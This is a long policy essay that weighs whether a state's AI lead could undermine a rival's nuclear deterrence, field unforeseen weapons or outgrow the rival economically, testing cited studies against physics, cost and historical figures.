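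In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak state can outbid a strong one if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet America, with thousands more warheads, has not been able to stop the North's weapons programme.

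Even a small risk of losing several cities outweighs most gains, so a rival's ability to launch a second strike limits how much the leader can demand, however large the leader's economy or army. The leader can still make many smaller demands. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) points out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because nobody believed that the United States would risk its own cities over it. A nuclear-armed rival could probably protect its own territory from a leader in AI, but it might lose every proxy war.

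### Why one surviving leg is enough

The United States, Russia and China each spread their nuclear weapons across missiles in silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. Any one of these forces could devastate an attacker, so the leader in AI has to defeat all of them at once.

Silos are the easiest targets to find because they never move. The rival can best protect its silo-based missiles by launching them before the attacker's warheads land. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. But Pimpale estimates in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that one fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in about 10 minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and give an order. Bombers on the ground are also vulnerable. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep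 into Russia and, by American estimates, destroyed about ten military aircraft at their bases.

A surprise attack might eliminate most silos and bombers without AI. Submarines at sea and truck-mounted missiles that have left their garrisons are much harder targets. Even if the leader had an independent 90 per cent chance of eliminating each of these four forces, its chance of eliminating all four would be only 66 per cent.

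Analysts disagree about whether AI could change this. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that by the mid-2030s AI could make satellites, interceptors and precise guidance cheap enough for a disarming strike. Fearon expects a rival's countermeasures to prevail, as do Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, in their interview with 80,000 Hours. The disagreement is over four tasks: finding submarines, finding trucks, disrupting command, and intercepting any missiles that survive.

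### Finding submarines

American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar and most radio waves, so navies search for submarines mainly by listening, but modern ones are very quiet. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently without either having detected the other.

AI could pick out faint signals by combining sonar with other sensors, such as radar satellites that look for a wake on the surface, but slow, deep submarines leave very little wake. A large submarine moving at 5 knots, 100 metres down, raises the water above it by about a millimetre, according to a simple estimate from fluid dynamics, while the surrounding waves are often over a metre high. The radar might also detect turbulence behind the submarine, but this too is weaker when the submarine is slow and deep.

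Pimpale also proposes satellites that shine lasers into the sea, and says some frequencies can reveal a submarine within 200 metres of the surface. Clear ocean water absorbs or scatters roughly 60 per cent of blue-green light every 30 metres, so only about five millionths of the light would survive the round trip to 200 metres. At 500 metres, a depth Chinese researchers are aiming for, the returning light would be about 90 million times weaker still. Better software can't recover the lost light, and cloud and sea ice block the laser altogether.

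Magnetic sensors can detect a submarine's steel hull, and Pimpale cites a Chinese detector with a range of 6 kilometres. The signal weakens with the cube of distance, so doubling the range requires a sensor eight times as sensitive.

His most speculative suggestion is to find submarines by detecting neutrinos, particles that their reactors emit and that pass through almost anything. A recent experiment at a Swiss power station registered roughly 400 neutrinos in 119 days with only 3 kilograms of material, but it was about 20 metres from a reactor far larger than a submarine's. At the same sensitivity, it would register one neutrino from a submarine 10 kilometres away about every 3,500 years. A detector 10,000 times as sensitive would still register only one about every four months.

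Underwater drones could search for the rival's submarines at closer range. If each could detect a submarine 5 kilometres away, watching 30 million square miles would take about a million drones. The leader could use far fewer by stationing them outside the rival's ports and having them follow each submarine as it left. However, small drones can't easily carry enough power for months at sea, and the rival can lead its submarines past friendly warships that would spot a pursuing drone.

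The rival can also jam sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China keep their missile submarines close to home, where their own ships and sensors can protect them. Fearon relays a suggestion that a state worried about its submarines being detected at sea could put them in a large lake, such as Superior or Baikal.

During parts of the Cold War, the United States could track most Soviet missile submarines, which were noisy and at first had to pass through a narrow gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The physicist Tom Stefanick, whose 2025 study both Pimpale and Winter-Levy cite, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Roger Bradbury and colleagues at the Australian National University thought the oceans would probably become transparent by the 2050s, in *Transparent Oceans?* (2020). Neither study supports a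 date in the mid-2030s, but neither assumes that one side has a decisive AI lead.

The leader would also need to find every missile submarine. The United States usually has eight or nine at sea. If an attacker had an independent 90 per cent chance of tracking each of eight submarines, it would have only a 43 per cent chance of tracking all eight. To raise that to 92 per cent, it would need a 99 per cent chance of tracking each one.

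### Finding mobile launchers

Trucks on roads are easier to see than submarines, and radar satellites can spot them through cloud or darkness. How often a satellite passes matters greatly, because a truck driving at 50 kilometres an hour can be anywhere in an area of almost 2,000 square kilometres 30 minutes after it was last seen, but only about 2 square kilometres after one minute. The United States plans to launch the first satellites of a network for tracking moving vehicles in 2028. AI could search the satellites' images and help to build more satellites.

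Mobile missile launchers used to be hard to find and destroy, but attackers have become much better at it. In the 1991 Gulf War, American-led forces flew about 1,500 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles, yet the official *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) could not confirm that they had destroyed a single mobile launcher. In June 2025 Israel said that it had put about half of Iran's launchers out of action in 12 days. But Israeli aircraft controlled the sky over Iran, and a first strike on a nuclear-armed rival would have to disable nearly all its launchers in minutes.

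Russia and China normally keep their launchers in garrisons, so an attacker who struck by surprise might not need to search for them. Keeping some on patrol would fix this weakness, but it would cause more wear and a greater risk of accidents. The rival could also cover remote roads with metal mesh, which blocks radar, and add fabric to block cameras. Pimpale thinks this would take only months. The leader could respond with satellites that detect exhaust gases, and the rival could then use sealed tunnels or electric trucks.

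By then, the rival would have turned a cheap mobile force into an expensive network of shelters, though the network could still protect its missiles. In 1979 the United States planned to shuttle 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters, which would have forced an attacker to hit 23 shelters for every missile. It later dropped the plan, partly because of the cost.

Pimpale considers launchers the easiest of the hidden weapons to find, and the evidence supports him when they are in garrison or on open roads. His case is much weaker against a rival that has already built shelters and decoys.

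### Disrupting command and communications

A rival cannot retaliate if its leaders don't learn of the attack, or if their orders don't reach the missiles. AI could help the attacker find flaws in warning and command software, identify insiders who might cooperate, or feed false data into those systems so that officials doubt a real warning.

Much of this equipment is old, simple and cut off from other networks. Goldstein and Salib note that hackers cannot attack the weapons directly because they are not connected to a network. Isolation can be breached, as when the Stuxnet worm reached isolated equipment at an Iranian nuclear site. But an attacker that checks whether its access still works risks revealing it. Fearon suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes, which would protect orders much as one-time pads protect embassy messages.

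Disrupting command also gains the leader only time. The leader still has to destroy the missiles, because they may receive a launch order later. Each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. Russia's Perimeter system can reportedly transfer launch authority to officers in a bunker. Pimpale accepts that a prepared rival could keep its silos connected with many cheap, duplicate cables.

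The main drawback of such measures is the risk of a mistaken launch. In 1979 or 1980 (accounts differ), President Carter's national security adviser was a minute from telling him that a Soviet attack was on its way when he learned from a second call that it was a false alarm. A rival that lets more people launch missiles, or launches them automatically, is harder to disarm but more likely to start a war by accident.

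### Intercepting the missiles that survive

Missile defence could make up for failures in the other three tasks. The leader can attack a missile while its engine is burning, while its warheads coast through space for about 20 minutes, or in the last seconds as they fall.

The United States has 44 interceptors to defend its whole territory against long-range missiles. Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of hitting a warhead, which is close to the system's record in planned tests. If each attempt is independent, a warhead has a 0.45ⁿ chance of getting past *n* interceptors.

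| Interceptors fired at each warhead | Chance that a warhead gets through | Expected hits from 10 warheads | Expected hits from 100 warheads | Interceptors needed for 100 warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 4.5 | 45 | 100 |
| 2 | 20% | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.4 | 4 | 400 |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.02 | 0.2 | 800 |

The present system could engage only 11 warheads if it fired four interceptors at each. An American missile submarine normally carries about 90 warheads. Even a defence with 400 interceptors would probably let through about four of 100 warheads, enough to kill millions of people. Firing eight interceptors at each warhead would give an 85 per cent chance of stopping all 100.

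These figures rest on assumptions that favour the defence. If a shared software fault makes every interceptor miss, firing eight is no better than firing one. Decoys are an even bigger problem, because space has no air to slow a light balloon more than a heavy warhead. If each warhead travelled with nine convincing decoys, the leader would need 8,000 interceptors instead of 800. Pimpale suggests hitting each object with a laser pulse, which would nudge a balloon off course but barely move a warhead. No country is known to have such a system in service.

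Interceptors in orbit could attack missiles before they release warheads or decoys. But at any moment most interceptors are over the wrong part of the world, so the leader needs a huge number. Pimpale allows for 100,000 to stop ten missiles from one submarine. That number looks cautious, because the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) estimated that stopping ten fast-burning North Korean missiles would take about 16,000.

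Pimpale's cost estimate looks much less plausible. He puts the price of all 100,000 interceptors at $20 billion, half to build them and half to launch them. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that a far smaller system, able to stop only one or two North Korean missiles, would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years. Pimpale assumes that launch costs will fall from about $1,600 a kilogram to $100, and that an interceptor will cost $100,000 instead of the roughly $1 million suggested by a 1988 estimate. Without those two reductions, his own figures give a total of about $250 billion to $300 billion. Interceptors in low orbits also fall back to Earth, so the leader would have to keep replacing them.

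A rival could avoid missile defences by delivering nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to attack coastal cities, although Pimpale thinks sonar and ordinary torpedoes could stop it. Fearon points out that states fail to keep out large quantities of illegal drugs, and that a rival might smuggle in small nuclear bombs by the same routes. The leader could not be sure of finding them all. But if it found one, the discovery might start the war the rival was trying to prevent.

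### What automation does to the cost-exchange ratio

The *cost-exchange ratio* is what one side must spend to offset each dollar the other side spends. In Pimpale's example, the rival can build another missile for $1 million, and the leader needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it. The ratio is 10, so the rival can stay ahead by buying more missiles. If automation cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile's price stays the same, the ratio falls to 0.1, and the leader can stop each new missile for a tenth of what the rival spent on it.

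That calculation assumes one interceptor per missile. If the leader fires four, the ratio is 0.4. If the missile carries eight warheads and the leader fires four interceptors at each warhead, the leader spends $3.2 million and the ratio rises to 3.2, not counting the price of the extra warheads. Pimpale expects the leader to lower this ratio by putting many small interceptors on one rocket. A much richer leader could also afford a ratio above 1, so economic growth would help it even if automation did not.

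The claim that automation could cut prices tenfold is doubtful. Pimpale supports it with the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly. Research and development took 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales took 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent went on making and launching rockets. If AI eliminated all the other costs, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. For a tenfold cut, AI would also have to remove about 70 to 80 per cent of the cost of making and launching the rockets.

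Pimpale argues that part of that remaining cost also pays for office work, which is hidden in the price of components. For example, a device that helps a satellite find its orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Large orders would spread the cost of that office work over more units. But he says mass production is his greatest technical uncertainty, because much of what factory workers know is not written down for an AI to learn.

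The cost of construction is another obstacle. He expects the price of a ground-based American interceptor to fall from $70 million to $3 million, but each one currently sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for labour and materials. Unless several interceptors shared a silo, the combined price would fall from $91 million to $24 million, which is less than fourfold.

Pimpale's forecast therefore depends on several large improvements arriving together. If they do, the rival would still be paying the old prices for its countermeasures. Even then, he thinks the leader would need two to four years to build its surveillance network and three to five to build its missile defences. The rival would see the interceptors being deployed and could start building decoys and shelters immediately, but new submarines would take at least five to seven years. These measures may only delay a leader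 whose AI keeps improving.

### The confidence to try it

A leader with the means to disarm a rival may still not be confident enough to use them. If losing several cities would be 100 times as bad as victory would be good, the leader should attack only if it thinks success is more than 99 per cent likely. Even 300 successful full tests in a row would barely establish that figure, because a plan that fails one time in 100 would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all, and the leader cannot run even one.

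Much of Fearon's case is that a disarming attack would depend on thousands of steps that nobody has ever carried out together, against an enemy trying to disrupt them. AI could run better simulations, but there would be no real attack to check them against. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with "100% certainty" where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

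The leader could test some parts of a disarming strike in advance. For instance, it could follow the rival's submarines for a year and record how often it lost them. That would be useful evidence about an ordinary year, but the rival might change its patrols in a crisis. The leader also could not tell whether other submarines had gone to sea undetected.

History suggests that leaders want a large margin of safety. In the 1980s the United States could locate most Soviet missile submarines. According to Pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 found that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos, yet the United States did not attack. Moral objections mattered too, and better guidance could weaken them. Accurate missiles can destroy silos with much smaller warheads, which Pimpale thinks could reduce the deaths from millions to tens of thousands. His estimate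 assumes that the attack works, and if it fails, the deaths on both sides could still run into the millions.

For a large nuclear power that moves its forces and watches for new threats, the published evidence supports the view of Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani, at least into the mid-2030s. Pimpale makes a stronger case that an unprepared rival could become vulnerable for a few years. A leader might also be overconfident. Fearon thinks the greater danger is a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

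### Smaller arsenals and states without nuclear weapons

Countries with few weapons are easier to disarm. Britain can launch nuclear weapons only from its four submarines, and it usually keeps one at sea. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of tracking any one submarine would have a 90 per cent chance of tracking every British submarine at sea, but a 43 per cent chance of tracking all of them if there were eight, as in the American case.

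Missile defence also works much better against a small force. If a first strike left North Korea with five single-warhead long-range missiles, the United States could fire eight of its existing interceptors at each warhead. If each interceptor had a 55 per cent chance of success and failures were independent, the chance of stopping all five warheads would be 99 per cent. A small nuclear state therefore has more reason to worry about modest improvements in AI than a large one does, and gets more protection from each extra submarine or hidden launcher.

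Alliances can make it harder to disarm a rival. An attack on the United States could bring Britain and France into the war, so an attacker might have to disarm all three at once. States without nuclear weapons depend on a nuclear-armed ally's promise to defend them, and must hope that the ally would risk its own cities to keep it. Without that protection, only their conventional defences and the other harms of a war would limit what the leader could demand.

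## Fielding weapons the rival has not foreseen

A rival can prepare for a better missile because it knows what missiles do, but it does not know what to harden, hide or move against a weapon it has never imagined. Once the weapon appears, the rival has to work out what it is, then design, build and distribute a defence. Until the defence is in place, the leader can use the weapon almost freely. Faster science would shorten the time between new weapons. If the rival needs two years to counter each one and one appears every four years, it is exposed half the time. If one appears every six months, it faces about four unanswered weapons at any moment.

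Complete surprise has been rare so far. *Report of the Defense Science Board 2008 Summer Study on Capability Surprise* (John and Stein, 2010), written for the US Department of Defense, concludes that the existence of a new technology rarely surprises armed forces. More often, an enemy surprises them by using a familiar technology in a new way or fielding it sooner than expected. The Soviet Union announced its plans for Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and published its radio frequencies before launching it in 1957. Americans were still surprised because they had assumed they would be first. American stealth aircraft later surprised the Soviet Union, although the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published some of the underlying mathematics in 1962.

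That record comes from a century in which human scientists made the discoveries, and most of them published, changed jobs and talked about their work. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, still think a new technology is unlikely to appear without warning, because research is so open. Their argument is weaker if the leader's AI does the research inside a guarded data centre.

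### The weapons people expect

Hendrycks and colleagues use the word "superweapon" for a breakthrough that could upset the balance between states as nuclear weapons did. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse list further destructive technologies in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The table combines the two lists.

| Possible weapon | How speculative it is |
|---|---|
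| Cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure all at once | Hackers have caused short regional blackouts, but never a lasting national collapse |
| Next-generation drones, including swarms of tiny ones | Armies already use small drones in huge numbers; insect-sized swarms remain a projection |
| Exotic devices that damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse | A 1962 nuclear test in space put out streetlights in Hawaii; the "exotic" kinds are undefined |
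| Sensors that find every submarine and mobile launcher, or a near-perfect missile defence | Parts exist, but complete systems look doubtful before the mid-2030s |
| "Fog of war machine" that generates elaborate deceptions | Armies use decoys and faked recordings; nobody has deceived a whole state this way |
| New biological weapons | States built such weapons in the twentieth century; far deadlier ones are a forecast |
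| Much larger nuclear arsenals | These need no new science, only far more industry |
| Machines that assemble products atom by atom | Living cells do something similar, but no general-purpose machine exists |
| "Unknown unknowns" | Nobody can estimate their likelihood |

A rival can at least begin to study a weapon once somebody has named it, so most of this table describes weapons that are only partly unforeseen. The last row is the difficult one, and Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. That is a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't show how much to spend.

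### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. If progress since 1925 had happened at that speed, the first atomic test would have come around 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

Their model starts from the amount of research effort in the world. Discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Allowing for both, they calculate that effort would have to grow about 600-fold in ten years, or nearly double every year. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, but they estimate that the research effort AI systems could supply was growing about 25-fold a year in early 2025. Even in their conservative scenario, it grows fivefold a year once AI matches human researchers, or roughly ten-millionfold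 over the decade.

Some research also needs slow experiments and scarce equipment. To allow for this, Forethought raises the required growth to 10,000-fold, which the conservative scenario still exceeds by a factor of a thousand. But Forethought guessed the size of this allowance and assumed that thinking can substitute for experiments. If a material has to sit in seawater for a year to show whether it corrodes, ten million extra researchers will not get the answer sooner unless they find a way to avoid the test.

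MacAskill and Moorhouse answer this well for progress as a whole. The pace of progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if particle physics did not advance at all. This also makes the claim less alarming for weapons, since a century's worth of progress in mathematics might break every cipher in use but would not by itself produce a new kind of ship.

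AI researchers are divided on how soon explosive technological progress would follow AI that outperforms people at every task. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that it would follow within two years and an 80 per cent chance within 30 years. The respondents' expertise in AI does not extend to how long it takes to build a missile factory. Mazarr expects more gradual change, which would give a rival more warning.

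### From an idea to a weapon in use

A new weapon passes through five steps: conception, testing, production, fielding and use. AI could speed up some of these steps much more than others. The figures below are invented and cover one weapon until it is ready to use.

| Step | Years without AI | Years with AI | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 5 | 0.05 | Very little, if a computer can check the idea |
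| Test | 4 | 2 | Experiments, prototypes and trials |
| Production | 4 | 2 | Factories, machine tools and materials |
| Fielding | 2 | 1 | Transport, bases and training |
| **Total** | **15** | **5.05** | |

In this example, AI makes the idea stage 100 times faster, but the weapon arrives only three times sooner. That may still be too soon for the rival to defend itself. The rival probably cannot see the idea stage, so its warning begins with the first test, and AI cuts that warning from ten years to five. A countermeasure that takes six years to develop would be ready four years before the weapon if neither side used AI, but a year after it if only the leader did.

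There is a strong case that AI can produce ideas much faster where a computer can check the answer. Generous and colleagues compare human and AI searches for a method of factoring large numbers. Half a dozen mathematicians might cost more than a million dollars a year and produce one promising approach. AI agents could generate and test a thousand approaches in minutes for a few hundred dollars.

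Simulation can also replace some tests. FourCastNet, an AI weather model, runs 45,000 times faster than conventional simulations, according to its developers. Generous and colleagues calculate that faster computers alone would not have brought such a gain until 2045. However, FourCastNet learned from decades of weather records, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, learned from shapes that experimenters had measured over half a century. No such record exists for a weapon that works in an entirely new way, and a simulation of it may be wrong in exactly the respects that matter.

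A large number of predictions can also make physical progress look faster than it is. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind announced that AI had found nearly 400,000 new stable materials. Finding that many would have taken more than a century at the earlier rate of about 2,500 a year. But laboratories had independently made only 736 of them, about 0.2 per cent. Researchers at an automated laboratory in California reported that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, but Josh Leeman and colleagues (2024) examined the data and concluded that it had not made any new material.

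AI's best-known scientific results of 2026 are mostly mathematical and needed computers but no laboratory: the proofs that await verification, the attack on HAWK and the quantum algorithm for lattices. In laboratory science, OpenAI reported in February 2026 that GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks, had designed about 36,000 experiments and cut the cost of making one test protein by 40 per cent. Robots ran the experiments, while people still prepared supplies and loaded the machines. The result is useful evidence that AI can improve a known process by trial and error, but much weaker evidence that it can invent a technology nobody expected.

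In November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but they added that other countries would try to keep one secret. Public results since then have come closest to such a breakthrough in computer security, where the weapon is software and the leader does not need to manufacture anything.

Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that even brilliant ideas for physical weapons have to go through procurement and production, which takes time. AI might eventually remove that delay too. Forethought describes an "industrial explosion" in which robots build factories that make more robots, and output doubles every few years or even months. It expects a fairly gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable robots. A rival would probably notice that much construction, but might not know what the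 factories were for.

A state can also have the best device and use it badly. Britain, Germany, the United States and Japan were all working on radar by the early 1930s. Germany led in the technology, but by 1939 Britain was better at using it, according to *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015). The rival may therefore have some time to respond after the leader fields a weapon, while the leader's forces are still learning how best to use it.

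### How long earlier countermeasures took

Five surprises from the two world wars give an idea of how much time a defender needs.

| Weapon and first major use | Time to a countermeasure | What made it possible, or prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine gas at Ypres, April 1915 | Days for improvised cloth pads; about 11 weeks to equip the whole British army with better masks | Chemists recognised the gas, and simple materials gave some protection |
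| German magnetic mine, autumn 1939 | About a month for the first protection of ships; a reliable way to sweep the mines followed in early 1940 | The British recovered a mine intact and already understood the principle |
| Radar-jamming foil over Hamburg, July 1943 | Weeks for new fighter tactics; several months for widespread use of a less vulnerable radar | Germany had spare fighters and could change radar frequencies |
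| V-2 ballistic missile, September 1944 | No means of interception; the attacks ended after six and a half months | Allied armies overran or cut off the launching areas |
| Atomic bomb, August 1945 | No defence; four years until the Soviet Union tested its own | The Soviet Union had spies, an existing project and the will to spend heavily |

Defenders recovered fastest when they could examine the weapon and already knew the science. In November 1939 a German aircraft dropped a magnetic mine on a mudflat in the Thames estuary, and a British naval team took it apart. Time magazine reported during the war that Britain had neutralised the mine within a month. This overstates the speed, since clearing the mines took longer than protecting ships from them. Britain still recovered remarkably quickly, though its recovery depended on the German aircraft dropping the mine carelessly.

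Knowing about a weapon in advance did not always help. A German deserter described the gas cylinders to the French about a week before the attack at Ypres, and senior officers did not act on the warning. British intelligence identified the V-2 programme in 1943, and bombers struck its research station that August. The raid delayed the missile, but no gun or fighter could stop one in flight, and V-2s killed about 2,700 people in Britain.

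StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2018) describes the foil as strips cut to the right length to jam German radar. Both sides knew about it. Britain held it back for more than a year for fear that Germany would copy it, and Germany held back its own version for the same reason. On the first night over Hamburg, Britain lost 12 of 791 bombers. Less than four weeks later, in bright moonlight, it lost 40 of 596 in the attack on the V-2 research station. German crews had recovered quickly, but the foil never became useless, and warships still use it against missiles.

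These cases probably make defence look easier than it would be against a decisive AI lead. Germany introduced most of these surprise weapons, but its enemies had more factories, more soldiers and time to use them. An AI leader might have both the surprising weapon and the larger economy. The atomic bomb is the only case in the table in which the side with more resources also had the surprise. Japan surrendered nine days after Hiroshima, too soon for anyone to develop a countermeasure, although the Soviet Union's entry into the war also influenced its leaders.

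### Why the atomic monopoly achieved so little

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. In those years the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, helped communists take power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin that summer, although many American officials had expected the American monopoly to make the Soviets more cooperative.

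One reason is that the Americans had shown the bomb worked but had barely fielded it. They had few bombs and could not use them quickly. David Alan Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) puts the stockpile at nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. None of the 50 was assembled, and 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. Only about 30 bombers could carry the bombs.

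Using the bombs might not have won the war either. The Harmon report, a secret American study of May 1949, estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. It also concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe, so Moscow could have retaliated even without atomic bombs.

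Stalin also took care not to look frightened. David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the American atomic monopoly made Soviet diplomats more stubborn, because they thought concessions would invite further pressure. American leaders had doubts about killing millions of people to settle a dispute over Berlin, so their threat to use the bomb was not very believable.

The American atomic monopoly may still have had some effect. Soviet forces did not shoot down the aircraft that supplied West Berlin, and Stalin lifted the blockade after 11 months. Fear of atomic war might have contributed, but so did the success of the airlift and a Western embargo on trade with the Soviet zone.

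How much this should reassure a modern rival depends on which reason mattered most. If the main obstacle was the shortage of bombs, a leader with automated factories could overcome it. The American stockpile reached about 300 bombs in 1950, a year after the monopoly ended, so the United States never had a large arsenal while it was the only atomic power. If Soviet resolve and the threat to Western Europe mattered most, a larger arsenal would have changed less. The Harmon report suggests that both mattered, since even a successful attack on 70 cities would have left the Soviet army able to march.

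### Preparing for a weapon nobody can name

Some preparations work against many weapons because they depend on what the rival is protecting, not on how the leader attacks it. *Dispersal* spreads valuable things out, so that an attack on one place destroys less. It helps against bombs, drones and most other weapons that damage a limited area, but does little against a contagious disease or malicious code that reaches every copy of a program.

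*Redundancy* provides spares, which help most when they differ from one another. Suppose an unknown weapon leaves each type of communication system a 20 per cent chance of surviving. With five copies of one system, the chance that any survives is still only 20 per cent, because whatever disables one disables all. With five systems that work in unrelated ways, the chance that at least one survives is 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵). Five different systems cost more to build and maintain than five copies of one, which is why organisations tend to standardise in peacetime.

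Concealment protects against any weapon that its user has to aim. Decoys add protection and may still work when the weapon changes. But the leader could surprise the rival with a new sensor, which would expose everything the rival had hidden from the old ones. A state that relies on concealment should therefore hide its forces in more than one way.

*Early intelligence* can reveal an unknown weapon, because tests, unusual purchases and new factories all leave traces. In 1949, according to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, aircraft carrying paper filters collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic test within days, though some senior American officials at first refused to believe the result. A CIA memorandum from July 1948 had given mid-1953 as the most probable date for the test, about four years too late. Langan Riekhof and Lin, who cite the memorandum,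 put the error at five years or more. Detecting the test was easier than predicting it, but air sampling could not detect a discovery made inside a data centre.

Choosing which warnings to act on may be harder than collecting them. John and Stein blame most surprises on this choice rather than a lack of imagination. If analysts are watching 1,000 possible weapons and the leader is building five, they might flag four of those five and 5 per cent of the other 995. That would produce about 54 warnings, only four of them correct. A government cannot build 54 defences, and after enough false alarms it may ignore the next warning.

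Analysts also tend to assume that the other side thinks as they do. After the United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, it expected the Soviet Union to see no need for one either. Soviet officials suspected that the American programme had continued in secret, and expanded their own. The West did not understand the scale of the Soviet programme until the 1980s and early 1990s.

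*Reserve capacity* lets a state respond quickly to a surprise. It includes idle workshops, stocks of common materials, engineers who can drop their normal work, and rules that let them skip the usual approvals. The United States launched its own satellite four months after Sputnik because it already had rockets and a satellite programme. John and Stein recommended a permanent office to rush new equipment into service, along with teams that play the enemy and look for weaknesses. Ordinary procurement is far too slow for this, and Generous and colleagues note that even modest changes to an American nuclear warhead typically take a decade.

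Reserves help only if the country survives the first attack and some countermeasure exists. Britain could make gas masks for its army in weeks, but spare factory space would not have produced a defence against the V-2 in 1944. The rival's AI could speed up the search for a countermeasure, and copying the leader's weapon may sometimes be the quickest response.

*Retaliation* covers the widest range of weapons, because a state can hit back without understanding what hit it. Generous and colleagues recommend preparing many different ways to retaliate so that no single breakthrough could disable them all, though they admit that this could start a dangerous arms race. Retaliation is punishment rather than denial, and it works only if the victim can identify the attacker, which might be too uncertain after a cyberattack or the use of a slow-acting biological weapon. The threat is also hard to believe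 after a small attack, such as the loss of one satellite, so a patient leader could use a new weapon in steps that never quite justify nuclear war.

All these preparations are weakest against a leader that waits until it has enough of a new weapon to win at once. Earlier attackers often revealed their weapons too soon. At Ypres, gas opened a gap of several kilometres in the Allied line, but the Germans had too few reserves ready to exploit it, and the Allies had weeks to make masks. A leader that uses AI to plan better might avoid that mistake.

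Waiting is also risky, because a weapon that nobody has tried in real conditions may not work. According to War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, the US Navy had hardly tested its main torpedo with live warheads before the Second World War, and American torpedoes remained faulty well into 1943. A leader has to weigh the risk that thorough testing will alert the rival against the risk that a hidden weapon will fail on the first day of a war. AI will make that choice easier only to the extent that simulations can replace real tests.

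## Growing faster than the rival

A leader could outgrow its rival without ever using its AI against anyone. Its AI systems could take over people's work, speed up research and control robots that build more robots, and the leader could reinvest the extra output in more machines.

A rival's firewalls and shelters cannot stop the leader's economy from growing faster. At most, the rival can withhold things the leader buys from it. *AI's Economic Winners*, an essay from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, gives the example of Nvidia. The company dominates the market for advanced chips but relies on minerals from China, which in turn needs the chips. The American and Chinese governments already use such dependence for leverage.

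### How a small lead could become a large one

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same steady percentage rate, one that starts twice as large stays twice as large. Tom Davidson's post for Forethought argues that AI able to do all mental and physical work could end this stability. Labour would become something an economy can manufacture, so a larger economy could add to its workforce faster and would grow at a higher percentage rate. Growth would then be *superexponential*, meaning that the rate itself rises over time. Davidson illustrates it with the equation

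*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is the time in years, and *k* is a constant that sets how much size speeds up growth. The equation follows from assuming that an economy of size *Y* grows at the rate *kY*. Suppose that the leader starts with an output of 2 and the rival with 1, and that *k* is 0.025 a year.

| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Rival's output | Rival's growth rate | Ratio of outputs |
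|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5% | 1 | 2.5% | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 10% | 1.33 | 3.3% | 3 |
| 15 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 | 4% | 5 |
| 19 | 40 | 100% | 1.9 | 4.8% | 21 |

The rival grows faster every year and almost doubles its output, yet it ends up with less than a twentieth of the leader's. It follows the leader's path 20 years behind, and reaches an output of 2 in year 20. By then the equation gives the leader an infinite output, which is impossible, so something must slow the leader down earlier. The gap could still be large. If neither economy could ever grow by more than 10 per cent a year, the leader's output would settle at about 7 times the rival's once the rival reached that rate too. With a limit of 20 per cent, it would settle at about 55 times.

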